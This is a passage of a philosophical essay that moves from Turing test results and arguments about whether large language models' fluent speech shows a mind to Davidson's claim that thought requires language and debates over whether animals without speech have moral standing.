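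| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

The undergraduates were harder to fool, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life. They judged LLaMa with the persona to be human in 45% of games, compared with 65% for the Prolific group. Even so, they chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a real fellow student 69% of the time.

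These results also meet Turing's 1950 forecast, though about a quarter of a century later than he expected. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met this easier standard even without the persona, since interrogators identified the human in 64% and 62% of those games.

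The results for GPT-4.5 also show that failing the Turing test can reveal little about whether a system thinks. Judges took the model for human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a persona with a style to adopt, but only 36% of the time under a different set of instructions. It is hard to believe that a few lines about slang gave it a mind. If GPT-4.5 could think at all, it could presumably think in the games it lost.

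When human players competed against GPT-4.5 with the persona, interrogators took the real person for the machine in 185 of 254 games. The interrogators had to choose one of the two, so their choice didn't mean they thought the person had no mind. But anyone who used these verdicts to decide who has a mind would have rejected a human being in nearly three-quarters of the games.

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic, but they seldom did. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in half of all games, but tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was a fairly good sign that a player was human. Some people judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a human. Bergen says in UC San Diego's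 *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

### Why passing no longer settles the matter

French and Turing both thought that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, and neither had to consider machines that learn from billions of sentences written by people. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue that this way of learning weakens the inference from conversation to consciousness.

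Their argument starts from mimicry in nature. Monarch butterflies are poisonous, and birds learn to avoid their wing pattern, which is a sign of the poison. Viceroy butterflies have evolved a similar pattern because the resemblance keeps birds away, so the pattern alone gives an expert no good reason to conclude that the viceroy is poisonous. It might still be poisonous, but the expert would need other evidence.

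A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on is a mimic in the same sense. People usually say "hello" to greet someone, but the toy says it because its designers knew how children would take it. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that large language models are far more complicated mimics. The first stage of the models' training strengthens whatever makes their output more like human text, because users will read such text as meaningful. A person who writes "I am in pain" usually does so because of the pain, but a language model may produce the same words just because people write such sentences.

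Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude that we cannot infer consciousness in these systems from the features that would normally indicate it in people. They do not conclude that the systems lack consciousness. They give a reason to expect fluent speech from a machine whether or not it has a mind, so fluent speech is weak evidence of a mind in the earlier calculation.

Children also learn to talk by copying, so the argument may seem to apply to them too. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that a child usually repeats a new word for an object because the child has understood that the word refers to it. They say much the same of Alex, a grey parrot that learned to say "four corner paper" when shown a square of paper. Alex's words tracked the shape of the paper, which is more than Descartes believed any parrot could do.

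The mimicry argument is weaker for systems that learn from more than text. Developers also reward models for correct answers and for completing tasks, and Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that such models are no longer pure mimics. They still think mimicry best explains why the models talk like us, but say the argument would not apply to systems trained mainly by dealing with the world directly. They also accept that a demanding enough audience could force a mimic to acquire the feature it imitates, such as long-term memory, because having one is the obvious way to behave for years as if one did.

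This concession matters more for intelligence than for feeling. An interrogator can check whether a player remembers what it said an hour ago, and a player without memory will eventually fail. It is much less clear which question about pain only a being that feels pain could answer, because people have described pain in writing so often and so well.

In their 2023 essay *What Has Feelings?*, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a closely related difficulty, which they call the gaming problem. Researchers look for behavior that suggests sentience, but a system trained on human writing can reproduce the behavior that people find persuasive, whether or not it feels anything. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because the training data already contain what people say when they are hurt, frightened or pleased. A crab that guards an injured claw did not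 learn to do so from human writing, so its behavior does not raise the same suspicion.

Both arguments are about beings that talk. They remove a reason for attributing minds to some machines, but they give no reason to deny minds to animals that never speak. They also do not rule out minds in talking beings with a different history. Schwitzgebel and Pober would by default treat an alien that greeted us from a spaceship as conscious, because we would have no reason to suspect that it was built to imitate us.

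### A conversational test for consciousness

In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed the AI Consciousness Test, which tries to deal with imitation. An examiner talks with a machine to find out whether it readily grasps ideas that people understand through their own experience. The examiner might begin by asking whether the machine thinks of itself as anything more than its physical parts. Harder questions concern swapping bodies or surviving death, and still harder ones concern philosophical puzzles about consciousness. At the most demanding level, the examiner looks for signs that the machine has come up with such ideas by itself.

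A machine that had read what people say about souls and inner experience could repeat it, so Schneider and Turner require developers to keep the machine away from such material before the test. Today's large language models do not meet this condition, because their training text is full of such material. Meeting it would be difficult, since a machine needs a lot of language to follow the questions, and ordinary language has many words for what people feel, want and dread. If developers removed all such talk, a conscious machine might fail for lack of vocabulary.

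Schneider and Turner regard passing the test as sufficient evidence of consciousness but not as necessary, because a being may have experiences without the language or concepts needed to answer the questions. They give infants and nonhuman animals as examples.

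## Can there be beliefs and desires without language?

Descartes took speech to be a sign of thought. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) went further and argued, mainly in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982), that nothing can think without language. He held that a creature has no thoughts unless it can interpret what someone else says. If he was right, a being without language has no beliefs or desires, however cleverly it behaves.

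Davidson used "thoughts" to mean what philosophers call propositional attitudes, such as believing, hoping or fearing that a gun is loaded. Each is an attitude toward something that can be true or false. He did not think all thinking is silent speech, and he allowed that people have thoughts they can't find words for.

### Malcolm's dog

The best-known example in this debate comes from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat toward an oak, but the cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this, runs to the oak, rears up against the trunk and barks into the branches. Malcolm held that someone watching could correctly say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

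Davidson asked what exactly the dog believes. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? A person can hold one such belief without the other. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, gives the example of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman is a hero but may not believe that Clark Kent is one, although they are the same man. We could find this out by asking her. It is hard to see what a dog could do to show that it was thinking of the tree as an oak and not as the oldest tree.

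One solution is to say which tree the dog's belief is about and leave open how the dog thinks of it. The philosopher David Armstrong argued that this is all people normally mean when they talk about an animal's beliefs. Davidson replied that the dog must still think of the tree in some way, and that to think of it as a tree, the dog would need many other beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn. He gave no fixed list, but he doubted that anyone could have good evidence that a creature that does not speak has so many general beliefs.

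Davidson's requirement sets the standard too high. A small child who does not know that trees are alive can still believe that her kite is in one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* reports a more general objection: no two people share all their background beliefs, so a strict version of the requirement seems to imply that no two people ever have beliefs about the same thing.

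John Searle objects that our failure to establish what a creature thinks does not prove that it thinks nothing. Davidson denied that he was relying on that inference. He also admitted that the problem of content shows only that there probably cannot be much thought without language, not that thought requires it.

José Bermúdez proposes working out what animals believe from what they do. On his approach, called success semantics, beliefs guide a creature's actions, and true beliefs lead it to act in ways that satisfy its desires. The dog wants to catch the cat and is trying to climb the oak. Climbing could satisfy that desire only if the cat were up the oak, so that is what the dog believes. Experiments could make the description of this belief more precise. If the dog behaved the same way after chasing a cat up a telephone pole, we would have reason to think its belief about the oak did not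 depend on seeing it as a tree.

The resulting description is coarser than one we could give of Lois Lane's beliefs, but it can still be true. Glock (2000) defends such a position in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, on which animals can have simple thoughts but not the full range of human ones. Searle also accepts limits, arguing that animals cannot think about marriages, money or days of the week, because such thoughts depend on institutions or symbols. A dog may expect its owner to come home, but probably not to come home on Tuesday.

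### Surprise and the concept of belief

Davidson's main argument does not depend on the problem of saying what a dog believes. It runs as follows:

1. A creature has no desires, hopes or other thoughts unless it has beliefs.
2. To have beliefs, it must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, it must have language.
4. Therefore, a creature without language has no thoughts.

To support the second premise, Davidson imagined believing that he had a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding no coin. He would be surprised. He thought that being surprised requires realizing that his earlier belief was false, not just believing one thing and then another, and that anyone who can realize this has the concept of belief. Davidson held that every creature with beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise, since a belief can turn out to be wrong.

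Davidson tested the idea on Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet invented by the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur lives alone on Earth and has no language. One day he heats a piece of unfamiliar metal and finds that he still cannot hammer it into shape. He tries again more slowly, paces about, then sits still for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he jumps up, builds a bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agreed that if Arthur was surprised, he had beliefs and could reflect on them. But Davidson's premises imply that a creature without language cannot be surprised, so he would have to say that Arthur only looked surprised and solved the problem without having any thoughts.

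Davidson supported the third premise with an idea he called triangulation. He argued that a creature can grasp the difference between what it believes and what is true only by comparing its own responses to the world with someone else's. Murphy, in *Donald Davidson*, illustrates this with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. In poor light, one reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other sees both the lion and the wrong reaction, and so has an example of a mistake. A monkey living alone could make the same mistake and suffer for it, but on Davidson's view it could never think that it had been mistaken.

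Even if grasping the idea of a mistake takes two creatures, it is unclear why they would need to talk. Roskies points out that they could respond to the same object, and to each other, through other kinds of joint action. Davidson thought language was necessary because each creature must attribute beliefs to the other. Robert Lurz replies that people attribute beliefs to dogs by watching what they do, so a creature without language might be able to do the same. Davidson acknowledged that his reasoning was questionable at several points.

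### Correcting an error without the concept of error

The premise that belief requires the concept of belief has drawn the most criticism. Searle, Michael Tye and Peter Carruthers argue that a creature can revise its beliefs in light of new evidence without knowing that it has beliefs.

Carruthers explains how surprise could work without the concept of belief. Something in the brain detects a conflict between "there is a coin in the pocket" and "there is no coin in the pocket", neither of which is about a belief. This makes the eyes widen, the body become more alert, and attention turn to the empty pocket. Surprise is the awareness of these changes.

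According to Roskies, Davidson's argument seems convincing because "the concept of belief" can mean several things. The table shows how each meaning affects the two disputed premises.

| Meaning of "the concept of belief" | Does having beliefs require it? | Does it require language? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding that others can have false beliefs | No, if children lack it until about four, since younger children clearly have beliefs | No, if infants already have it, as some experiments suggest |
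| Recognizing that the world can differ from how one took it to be | Possibly | No, since infants and monkeys react when their expectations fail |
| Being able to attribute beliefs to oneself and others | Davidson gives no convincing reason to think so | Unclear |

The psychologist Karen Wynn tested the expectations of five-month-old infants. She showed them a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Researchers have found similar reactions in monkeys, which never learn to speak.

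Davidson could reply that looking longer is not surprise in his sense, because the infants may only have detected a mismatch. That may be true, but he would then need another reason to think that every believer must be capable of surprise, since infants seem able to form expectations and correct them without it. And if detecting a mismatch is enough for surprise, creatures without language can be surprised.

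Young vervet monkeys sometimes give the wrong alarm call, and adults appear to correct them. Davidson argued that correcting behavior does not teach the learner that the behavior was incorrect. He compared toilet training a child or a dog to "fixing a bathtub so it will not overflow". On this view, changing how a monkey calls is not enough to give it the idea of a wrong call.

Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, uses this answer to argue that Davidson was skeptical about animal thought but did not deny it outright. On her reading, he held only that we could never establish that a creature without language has beliefs. This position is easier to defend, and it fits his remarks about how little evidence we have of what dogs believe. But it is hard to reconcile with *Rational Animals*, where he says that only creatures with language can think.

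### When does behavior point to belief?

People explain what dogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and the explanations often work. Davidson thought this did little to show that dogs have either. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's path by saying it wanted to destroy an airplane. The explanation would predict the missile's movements fairly well, but it would be false.

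In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen suggest a way to separate dogs from missiles. They argue that a belief is information that a creature can use for many purposes, depending on what else it believes and wants. If Harry believes that the sun is shining, he may go to the beach to get a tan or stay indoors to avoid skin cancer. By contrast, some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest because they detect a particular acid. Knowing that an ant has smelled the acid is enough to predict what it will do.

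Learning alone does not show that a creature has beliefs. The piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. It can learn that a particular person is harmless, but once it identifies a predator near the nest, it always responds with the same display. Starzak and Newen conclude that its information about predators is still tied to one action. They look for animals that use the same information in different ways, and they think this flexibility comes in degrees.

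We can apply this test without being able to say exactly what an animal believes. If a dog used what it had learned about a garden to find food, avoid a rival and get home, we would have good reason to think it had beliefs about the garden, even if we could not settle whether it thought of the oak as a tree.

Some insects show a little of this flexibility. Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to choose a corridor with the same color as the entrance. When the researchers replaced the colors with smells, the bees chose the corridor with the matching smell. Other bees, trained to choose the color that didn't match the entrance, chose the smell that didn't match. Both groups had apparently learned a rule about sameness or difference that was not tied to color. This is more than a fixed response to a particular stimulus, though it doesn't prove that bees have beliefs.

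### The ape that learns signs

In *Descartes's Language Test and Ape Language Research*, Sankey (2010) describes a dilemma about whether beliefs require language. Suppose that an ape learns to communicate in signs. Either it had a mind before the lessons, in which case a mind does not require language, or language is necessary for a mind and the ape acquired its mind by learning to sign.

Researchers disagree about whether any ape has learned a language. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee named Washoe as if she were a deaf child. By age five she reliably used 132 signs. Herbert Terrace then taught 125 signs to another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, but found little evidence of grammar. Nim's utterances averaged fewer than two signs, and only about 10% of his signing was spontaneous. Much of the rest copied what his teachers had just signed.

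A bonobo named Kanzi did better. Researchers spent two years teaching his adoptive mother, Matata, to communicate with symbols on a keyboard while Kanzi watched. She learned only six. On his first morning without her, Kanzi pressed the symbols for "apple" and "chase", picked up an apple and ran off, prompting a researcher to chase him. Later tests suggested that he followed simple rules in combining symbols.

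If Kanzi's symbols count as a language and Matata's six do not, lingualism implies that Kanzi has beliefs and desires and Matata has none. Yet both look for food, avoid danger and deal with other bonobos. Sankey thinks this broader range of behavior is a better guide to minds than language is. It is also hard to explain how Kanzi learned the symbol for "apple" if he could not already recognize and want apples.

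Davidson could accept that an ape gains its first thoughts by learning a language, because he believed much the same about children. He wrote that a week-old infant is no more rational than a snail, though the infant will probably become rational. On his account, a child's responses to its teachers gradually become complex enough to count as thoughts. But this gradual change does not fit easily with his view that there is a large gap between having no thoughts and having any. If the change is gradual, there should be creatures partway through it, and some animals may stay there all their lives.

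Learning symbols may extend a mind that an ape already has. Roskies describes a study in which chimpanzees had to judge whether the relation between two objects matched the relation between two others. Only chimpanzees that had learned symbols for "same" and "different" succeeded. The symbols seem to have made a new kind of reasoning possible, but the untrained chimpanzees could still have had beliefs about the objects themselves.

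### People who lose their language

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. In severe cases, people can hardly speak, write or understand sentences. If all reasoning depended on using language, they should also be unable to reason.

In *Agrammatic but Numerate*, Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men with severe aphasia who had great difficulty with grammar but could add, subtract, multiply and divide. They could also solve problems with brackets, which require doing the steps in the right order. In an earlier study, Varley and Michael Siegal (2000) found that a man with severely impaired grammar could still work out what someone with a false belief would think. This bears directly on Davidson's argument, because the man still had the concept of belief although he could no longer use language normally.

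Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson (2024) drew on such cases in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. They also cited brain scans showing that a network of regions, usually in the left half of the brain, becomes active when people read or listen to sentences but responds little when they do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Conversely, some people with intellectual disabilities speak fluently but reason poorly. Fedorenko and colleagues added that languages seem well suited to communication. For example, common words tend to be short, which saves effort.

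Their main opponents, such as the linguist Noam Chomsky, see language chiefly as an instrument of thought. They could reply that aphasia damages the ability to speak and understand but leaves an inner language intact. The brain scans count against this, unless the inner language lies outside the regions that process sentences. If it does, a being could have an inner language without ever being able to speak or understand a public one, so its silence would not show that it had no thoughts.

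Davidson's position is harder to test in this way. He argued that creatures come to have thoughts by communicating with one another, so he could agree that language is mainly for communication and still say that nobody would think without it.

The evidence from aphasia is also limited because these adults once had language. They may have needed it to learn arithmetic or to form the concept of belief, even if they no longer need it to use what they learned. Varley and colleagues restricted their conclusion to the mature mind. Studies of monkeys and bees avoid this problem, but their tasks are much simpler than arithmetic with brackets. Together, the studies suggest that some simple thinking never needs language and that some difficult thinking can survive its loss. It is still an open question whether a creature that never had language could learn the difficult kind.

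### From belief to feeling

Even if Davidson was right about beliefs and desires, creatures without language could still have feelings. Beliefs have content that can be true or false, which is why he thought believers must understand what it is to be mistaken. But an animal can feel pain in a burned paw without believing anything about it. Even in people, pain does not simply depend on belief, since people with phantom limb pain feel pain in a hand they know is gone.

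Davidson's example of the coin leaves room for feelings without beliefs. He said that without beliefs he could not be surprised to find his pocket empty, though he could be startled. Other emotions also depend on beliefs. Nobody can be pleased to have given up smoking without believing that they have. If animals had no beliefs, they would have no feelings of that kind, but they could still be in pain. Concluding that their pain does not matter would require a further argument, such as R. G. Frey's claim that creatures without desires have no interests.

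The philosopher Roger Fellows defended Davidson's conclusion with a different argument in *Animal Belief* (2000), and held that denying beliefs to animals has no moral implications. That goes too far, because nobody can deceive a creature without beliefs or break its trust, though people could still hurt it. Davidson wrote in a note to *Rational Animals* that he saw no reason to be less kind to creatures without thought or language than to those that have them.

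## Does moral standing require speech, or only feeling?

Jeremy Bentham, an English philosopher and legal reformer, took up this question in *Of the Limits of the Penal Branch of Jurisprudence* (1789). He wrote that other people and other animals are the two sorts of beings under human direction that are capable of happiness. He complained that ancient jurists had neglected animals' interests and so reduced them to the class of things. In a footnote, he asked what could justify leaving a being that feels at the mercy of a tormentor. He compared the treatment of animals with that of slaves, and thought the number of a being's legs was no better a reason than the color of a person's skin. He then considered the ability to reason and "the faculty of discourse".

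Jeremy Bentham pointed out that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old infant, and easier to converse with. He then asked what difference it would make if this were false. The question, he wrote, is not "Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?"

Critics of Descartes such as More had mostly argued that dogs and parrots have more of an inner life than he allowed. Bentham makes much the same argument when he compares animals with an infant, but he then changes the question to whether they can suffer. For Bentham, a dog that can suffer has a claim on the law even if Descartes was right that it has no thoughts.

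Bentham still thought that people may eat animals, because animals do not spend years dreading what will happen to them and a butcher can give them a quicker death than nature would. But he saw no reason why anyone should be free to torment them. Otto (2020), in *Bentham and the "Famous Footnote"*, argues that animal liberationists have misread the note as a plea for treating the interests of all species as equivalent, and that Bentham only wanted laws against cruelty. Otto is right about killing, but Bentham also asked why the interests of animals should not count for as much as those of people, allowing for differences in sensibility, and answered that "no reason can be given". For him, an animal's lack of foresight affects which things can harm it but does not make those harms count for less.

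### Frey's argument from interests

In *Interests and Rights* (1980), the philosopher R. G. Frey argued from the absence of language to the absence of moral claims:

1. A being has the kind of interests that could give it rights only if it has desires.
2. To desire something, it must have beliefs.
3. To believe something is to believe that a sentence is true.
4. Animals have no language, so they cannot believe that a sentence is true.
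5. Therefore animals have no interests of that kind, and no rights.

Frey began with desires rather than needs because a tractor needs oil, but nobody wrongs a tractor by letting it run out. To support the second premise, he gave the example of a book collector who, to want a Gutenberg Bible, must believe that his collection lacks one.

The third premise is hard to accept. A French speaker and an English speaker can both believe that it is raining, even if neither understands the other's sentence. The premise also leads to an infinite regress, because believing that it is raining would mean believing that the sentence "it is raining" is true, which is another belief and would require a belief about another sentence.

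Tom Regan, an American philosopher, replied in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that Frey's view leaves unexplained how children learn to talk. A child has to recognize balls before she can learn the word for them, just as Kanzi had to recognize apples.

Regan needed animals to have beliefs because he based their rights on being "subjects of a life". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of these subjects, who "want and prefer things, believe and feel things, recall and expect things". A creature that only felt pain would not meet this description. Regan held that being a subject of a life is sufficient for having rights, but left open whether it is necessary.

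Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation* (1975), can accept Frey's point about beliefs. He rejects the first premise because he thinks any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering. A mouse therefore has an interest in not being kicked down the road, while a stone does not. Singer also gives weight to preferences, which an animal can show by what it chooses, as when it moves from the sun into the shade.

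Frey accepted that animals suffer. The blogger KBJ, in *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (2008), quotes a passage in which Frey rejects the opposite reading of his work and writes that "animals can suffer, which they could not unless they were conscious". Frey thought animals lack the reflective awareness that lets people see experiences and acts as their own, and so be responsible for what they do. KBJ answers that nobody thinks animals are responsible for their acts, and that people can still wrong them.

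Given his concession, Frey must say that a dog in agony has no interest in the agony stopping. If being in agony includes wanting it to stop, then some desires require no sentences, and his second or third premise is false. Otherwise, a being can suffer terribly without having what Frey calls an interest, and we have reason to care about more than interests.

### Duties among those who can give reasons

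Contractualists connect standing with language in another way. They hold that moral rules are those that rational agents would agree on under fair conditions. John Rawls imagined agents who choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, desires or place in society. T. M. Scanlon imagines people who know these things and look for rules that no one else seeking agreement could reasonably reject. A being that cannot understand a rule cannot propose or reject it.

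Peter Carruthers argues that both versions leave animals out. In a later essay, *The Animals Issue*, he grants that most animals have beliefs and desires, and assumes for the sake of argument that their suffering is conscious. He still denies them moral standing, because they cannot govern their behavior by universal rules such as "Don't tell lies" or consider what would happen if everyone followed such a rule. The test is rational agency rather than speech, but it is difficult to see how anyone could reason about rules this way without something like a language. Species makes no difference, and Carruthers says rational Martians would have full standing.

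Regan objected that if the veil of ignorance hides people's sex and social position, it should hide their species too, and that agents who might turn out to be pigs would then protect pigs. Carruthers (1992), in *Contractualism and Animals*, replied that this would make it unclear where morality comes from or why anyone should care about it. On his view, human beings construct morality in order to live together, and want to justify their actions to others who can accept or refuse the justification.

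Animal lovers also cannot veto rules that ignore animals just because they feel strongly about them. Carruthers points out that other people care just as deeply about how their neighbors dress, make love and worship, so if strong feelings were enough for a veto, no rule would survive.

Infants cannot take part in the agreement either. Carruthers includes them because people are so attached to their children and aged parents that they would resist violently if the state were free to harm them. Rational agents would foresee this and give all human beings standing to keep the peace. He considers the objection that some societies have abandoned newborn twins or old people without collapsing. He replies that religious belief sustained these practices and that the societies were often close to starvation.

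This is close to what Bentham complained about. He wrote that animals' interests go unprotected because laws have been "the work of mutual fear", and animals have fewer means of making people afraid. The infants in Carruthers' argument are just as helpless, but they have relatives who will fight for them. That may explain why a government would protect infants, but it is a strange account of why hurting one is wrong, because the infant's own pain plays no part in it. In *Contractarianism Gone Wild*, Boonin-Vail argues that Carruthers' reasoning in fact gives animals as much moral standing as some human beings.

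Carruthers thinks there are limits on how people may treat animals. He objects to tormenting a dog in the street because it upsets those who see it, just as knocking down a beautiful old building upsets people who love architecture. But he admits that this reason does not protect animals from what happens in private, including in factory farms, where a distressed animal lover could be told "If it upsets you, don't think about it". To deal with private cruelty, he argues in *Contractualism and Character* that some acts are wrong only because of what they reveal about the person who does them. An astronaut who has left Earth forever and torments her cat for fun reveals that she is cruel, even though nobody will ever know.

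If the cat's pain made no claim on her, it is unclear why hurting it would reveal anything bad. Smashing a clock for fun, after all, is not cruel. Immanuel Kant offered a related explanation, that people who are cruel to animals become hard toward other people. Crary (2010), in *Minding What Already Matters*, answers him with the philosopher Mary Midgley's example of a shepherd who treats people better when he can take out his temper on his dogs. If Kant's explanation were complete, the shepherd would be right to keep doing this.

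The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas ties morality even more closely to speech. According to his discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it while taking part in a practical discussion. Many norms affect animals, but animals can't take part in such discussions. Habermas saw this difficulty and held that people have duties resembling moral ones toward animals they interact with, because those animals are vulnerable and depend on them. This protects a sheepdog more than a wild fish that has had no contact with people, although a trawler can hurt the fish just as badly.

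Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the Kantian tradition, suggests that morality can rest on the exchange of reasons and still protect beings that cannot take part in it. A person needs reason and language to demand that others not hurt her, but the wish to avoid pain behind that demand comes from what Korsgaard calls her "animal nature". If other people must respect that wish in her, they need some further reason to ignore it in a creature that has the same wish but cannot state it.

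### Trustees for those who cannot speak

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon considered letting a trustee speak for a being that cannot assess rules for itself. A rule would then be unacceptable if the trustee could reasonably reject it on the being's behalf. Suppose a rule would let farmers castrate piglets without pain relief. The piglets' trustee objects that the operation hurts them badly, while the farmers object that a ban would cost them a little money. If the pain is the weightier objection, the rule is unacceptable. The trustee needs to know what is bad for a piglet, but does not have to guess what it would say if it could talk.

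Scanlon offered this as one possibility for animals, without committing himself to it. He also thought that an animal's pain gives people a reason to prevent it, even if animals fall outside the part of morality that concerns what people owe one another.

Carruthers had already rejected a similar proposal for Rawls's theory, in which some of the agents behind the veil represent animals. He raised three objections:

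- The representatives would have no reason to settle for less than equal standing, which he considers far too much.
- If animals can have representatives, so can plants, mountains and ancient buildings.
- Nobody would appoint a representative for animals without already believing that animals deserve protection, which is what the agreement was supposed to establish.

The first objection is weaker against Scanlon's version, because the trustee must weigh the being's complaints against everyone else's. Scanlon had an answer to the second in a 1982 essay, where he wrote that justifying something to a being makes sense only if the being has a point of view. A mountain has no point of view, so its trustee would have nothing to report about how things are going for it.

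The charge of circularity is harder to answer. If trustees represent beings because those beings can feel, then feeling explains why they have standing, and the agreement only settles how to weigh their complaints against others. That would be a large concession for anyone who hoped agreement could explain all of morality. But Carruthers also makes a choice here when he describes moral rules as constructed by rational agents for rational agents. The organization Animal Ethics points out that who makes the rules and whom the rules protect are separate matters. The people who draw up a contract must understand it, but it can also protect beings who don't.

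Other philosophers think the theory can include animals. Cohen (2008) argues in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts* that the contracting parties can agree to norms that give some animals moral standing. Humphreys (2008) goes further, arguing in *On the Incoherence of the Exclusion of Non-Human Beings* that the theory is incoherent if it leaves them out.

### The argument from species overlap

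Bentham's remark about horses and infants has grown into a general argument against any test of standing that some human beings would fail. Philosophers often call it the argument from marginal cases, but Crary objects that the people in question are full human beings, not marginal ones. Lourenço (2023), in *Só falta falar!*, calls it the argument from species overlap and applies it to language:

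1. If moral standing requires language, then no being without language has moral standing.
2. Newborn infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities have no language.
3. These people have moral standing.
4. Therefore moral standing does not require language.

Lourenço is willing to assume that no animal has a language, since the argument works either way. The argument alone does not prove that any animal has moral standing. For that, we need to know what gives people without language their standing. If they have it because they can feel, then a dog that can feel has it too.

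Frey questioned the third premise. He wrote that it is not obvious that infants and people with severe disabilities have rights, and that the best arguments for giving them rights exclude animals. Few people would share his doubt. Most defenders of a language test would rather change the first premise so that a being can have standing without itself having language.

One proposal is that a being has standing if it belongs to a species whose members normally use language. A New York appeals court reasoned similarly in 2014, when the Nonhuman Rights Project asked it to recognize a chimpanzee named Tommy as a legal person. The court refused because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. It acknowledged in a note that some people cannot either, but said that human beings collectively can.

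Singer compares favoring one's own species with favoring one's own race. Some philosophers answer that being human is more than a biological fact, because people share a life of institutions and practices. But it would be odd to base standing on what is normal for a species, because a magpie that learned to converse as well as a person would then have none. We could grant standing to the magpie for its own abilities and to an infant for its species, but we would still have to explain why other people's abilities should affect how we treat someone who lacks them.

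Another proposal gives infants moral standing because most of them will learn to talk. But being likely to qualify for a right later doesn't give someone that right now, just as a medical student who will probably become a doctor cannot yet prescribe drugs. The proposal also leaves out people who will never learn to talk because of a disability. Allen Wood, an American Kantian, extends moral standing to beings that once had a rational nature, have part of one, or have the conditions it depends on. This covers many more people, but also many animals, since they can learn, remember and choose.

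A third approach relies on relationships. Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argues that every person is "some mother's child" and that others must respect the care this involves. Her view explains well why parents owe their children so much, but a stranger who hurts a child may wrong the child directly, not only by way of the parents. If the phrase also covers an orphan whom nobody has ever cared for, it means little more than that the orphan is human.

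Crary rejects moral individualism, her name for Singer and Regan's shared assumption that a being's own capacities determine how others should treat it. She argues that it implies people with advanced Alzheimer's disease deserve less consideration than other people, whereas we ordinarily think that they deserve special care and that taking advantage of them is especially vile. She borrows another example from the philosopher Cora Diamond. Parents who find their child mocking a person with an intellectual disability may be all the more outraged because the person does not understand the mockery.

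Singer replies that ordinary moral judgments cannot settle such questions, because relying on them would protect whatever prejudices people have. Crary answers that such judgments can be objective in their own right, and that Singer needs a specific reason to distrust these ones. She also thinks animals matter morally. She writes that tying up a hedgehog to use as a croquet ball is an abuse of the hedgehog, and that recognizing a creature as a human being or an animal has moral significance before anyone lists its capacities.

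This is a good objection to ranking beings by their abilities, but a test of suffering need not rank people with dementia lower, since they can still feel pain. The mockery is a better example for Crary, because the person seems to be wronged without suffering. It suggests that the ability to suffer is enough for standing but does not explain everything people owe to one another. The argument from species overlap still holds, because it requires only that people without language have standing, and Crary agrees that they do. Her own view may be harder to apply to an unfamiliar being that we do not recognize as human or animal.

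### Should defenders of animals appeal to language?

Gary Steiner, an American philosopher, argues in *Animals and the Moral Community* (2008) that animals can have rich inner lives without language or concepts, and that lacking these has no bearing on their moral status. By contrast, the Dutch philosopher Eva Meijer argues in *When Animals Speak* (2019) that animals have languages of their own, and that people have defined both language and politics in ways that exclude them. She holds that animals already act politically, for example when they resist what people do to them, and that people should look for ways to make decisions with them instead of only for them.

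Research on animal communication offers Meijer many examples. Current Affairs' *Animals Don't Need Words to Demand Respect* describes Egyptian fruit bats that make different calls in disputes over food and over sleeping positions, and vary them by which bat they are addressing. Young barn owls call differently when they are very hungry, and their nest-mates may respond by waiting an average of half an hour to eat. But the article warns that searching for humanlike language in a few animals could weaken the case for all the others. Biologists know of only a few species that address particular individuals as the bats do.

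The Nonhuman Rights Project's legal strategy carries the same risk. Its petition listed dozens of abilities that chimpanzees share with people, including planning, self-consciousness and intentional communication. Chimpanzees are a sensible choice for a first case because they resemble us closely. But if a court accepted the argument because of that resemblance, the ruling would not help hens.

Meijer broadens the definition of language, but whether she still makes it a requirement for moral standing depends on what she thinks language does. If animals had standing because they had language, a narrow definition would exclude many animals that can feel, while one broad enough to include every creature that signals to another would let in plants, which release chemicals that other plants respond to. Most people would then want to know whether plants can feel before worrying about how to treat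 them, so language would no longer decide which beings have moral standing.

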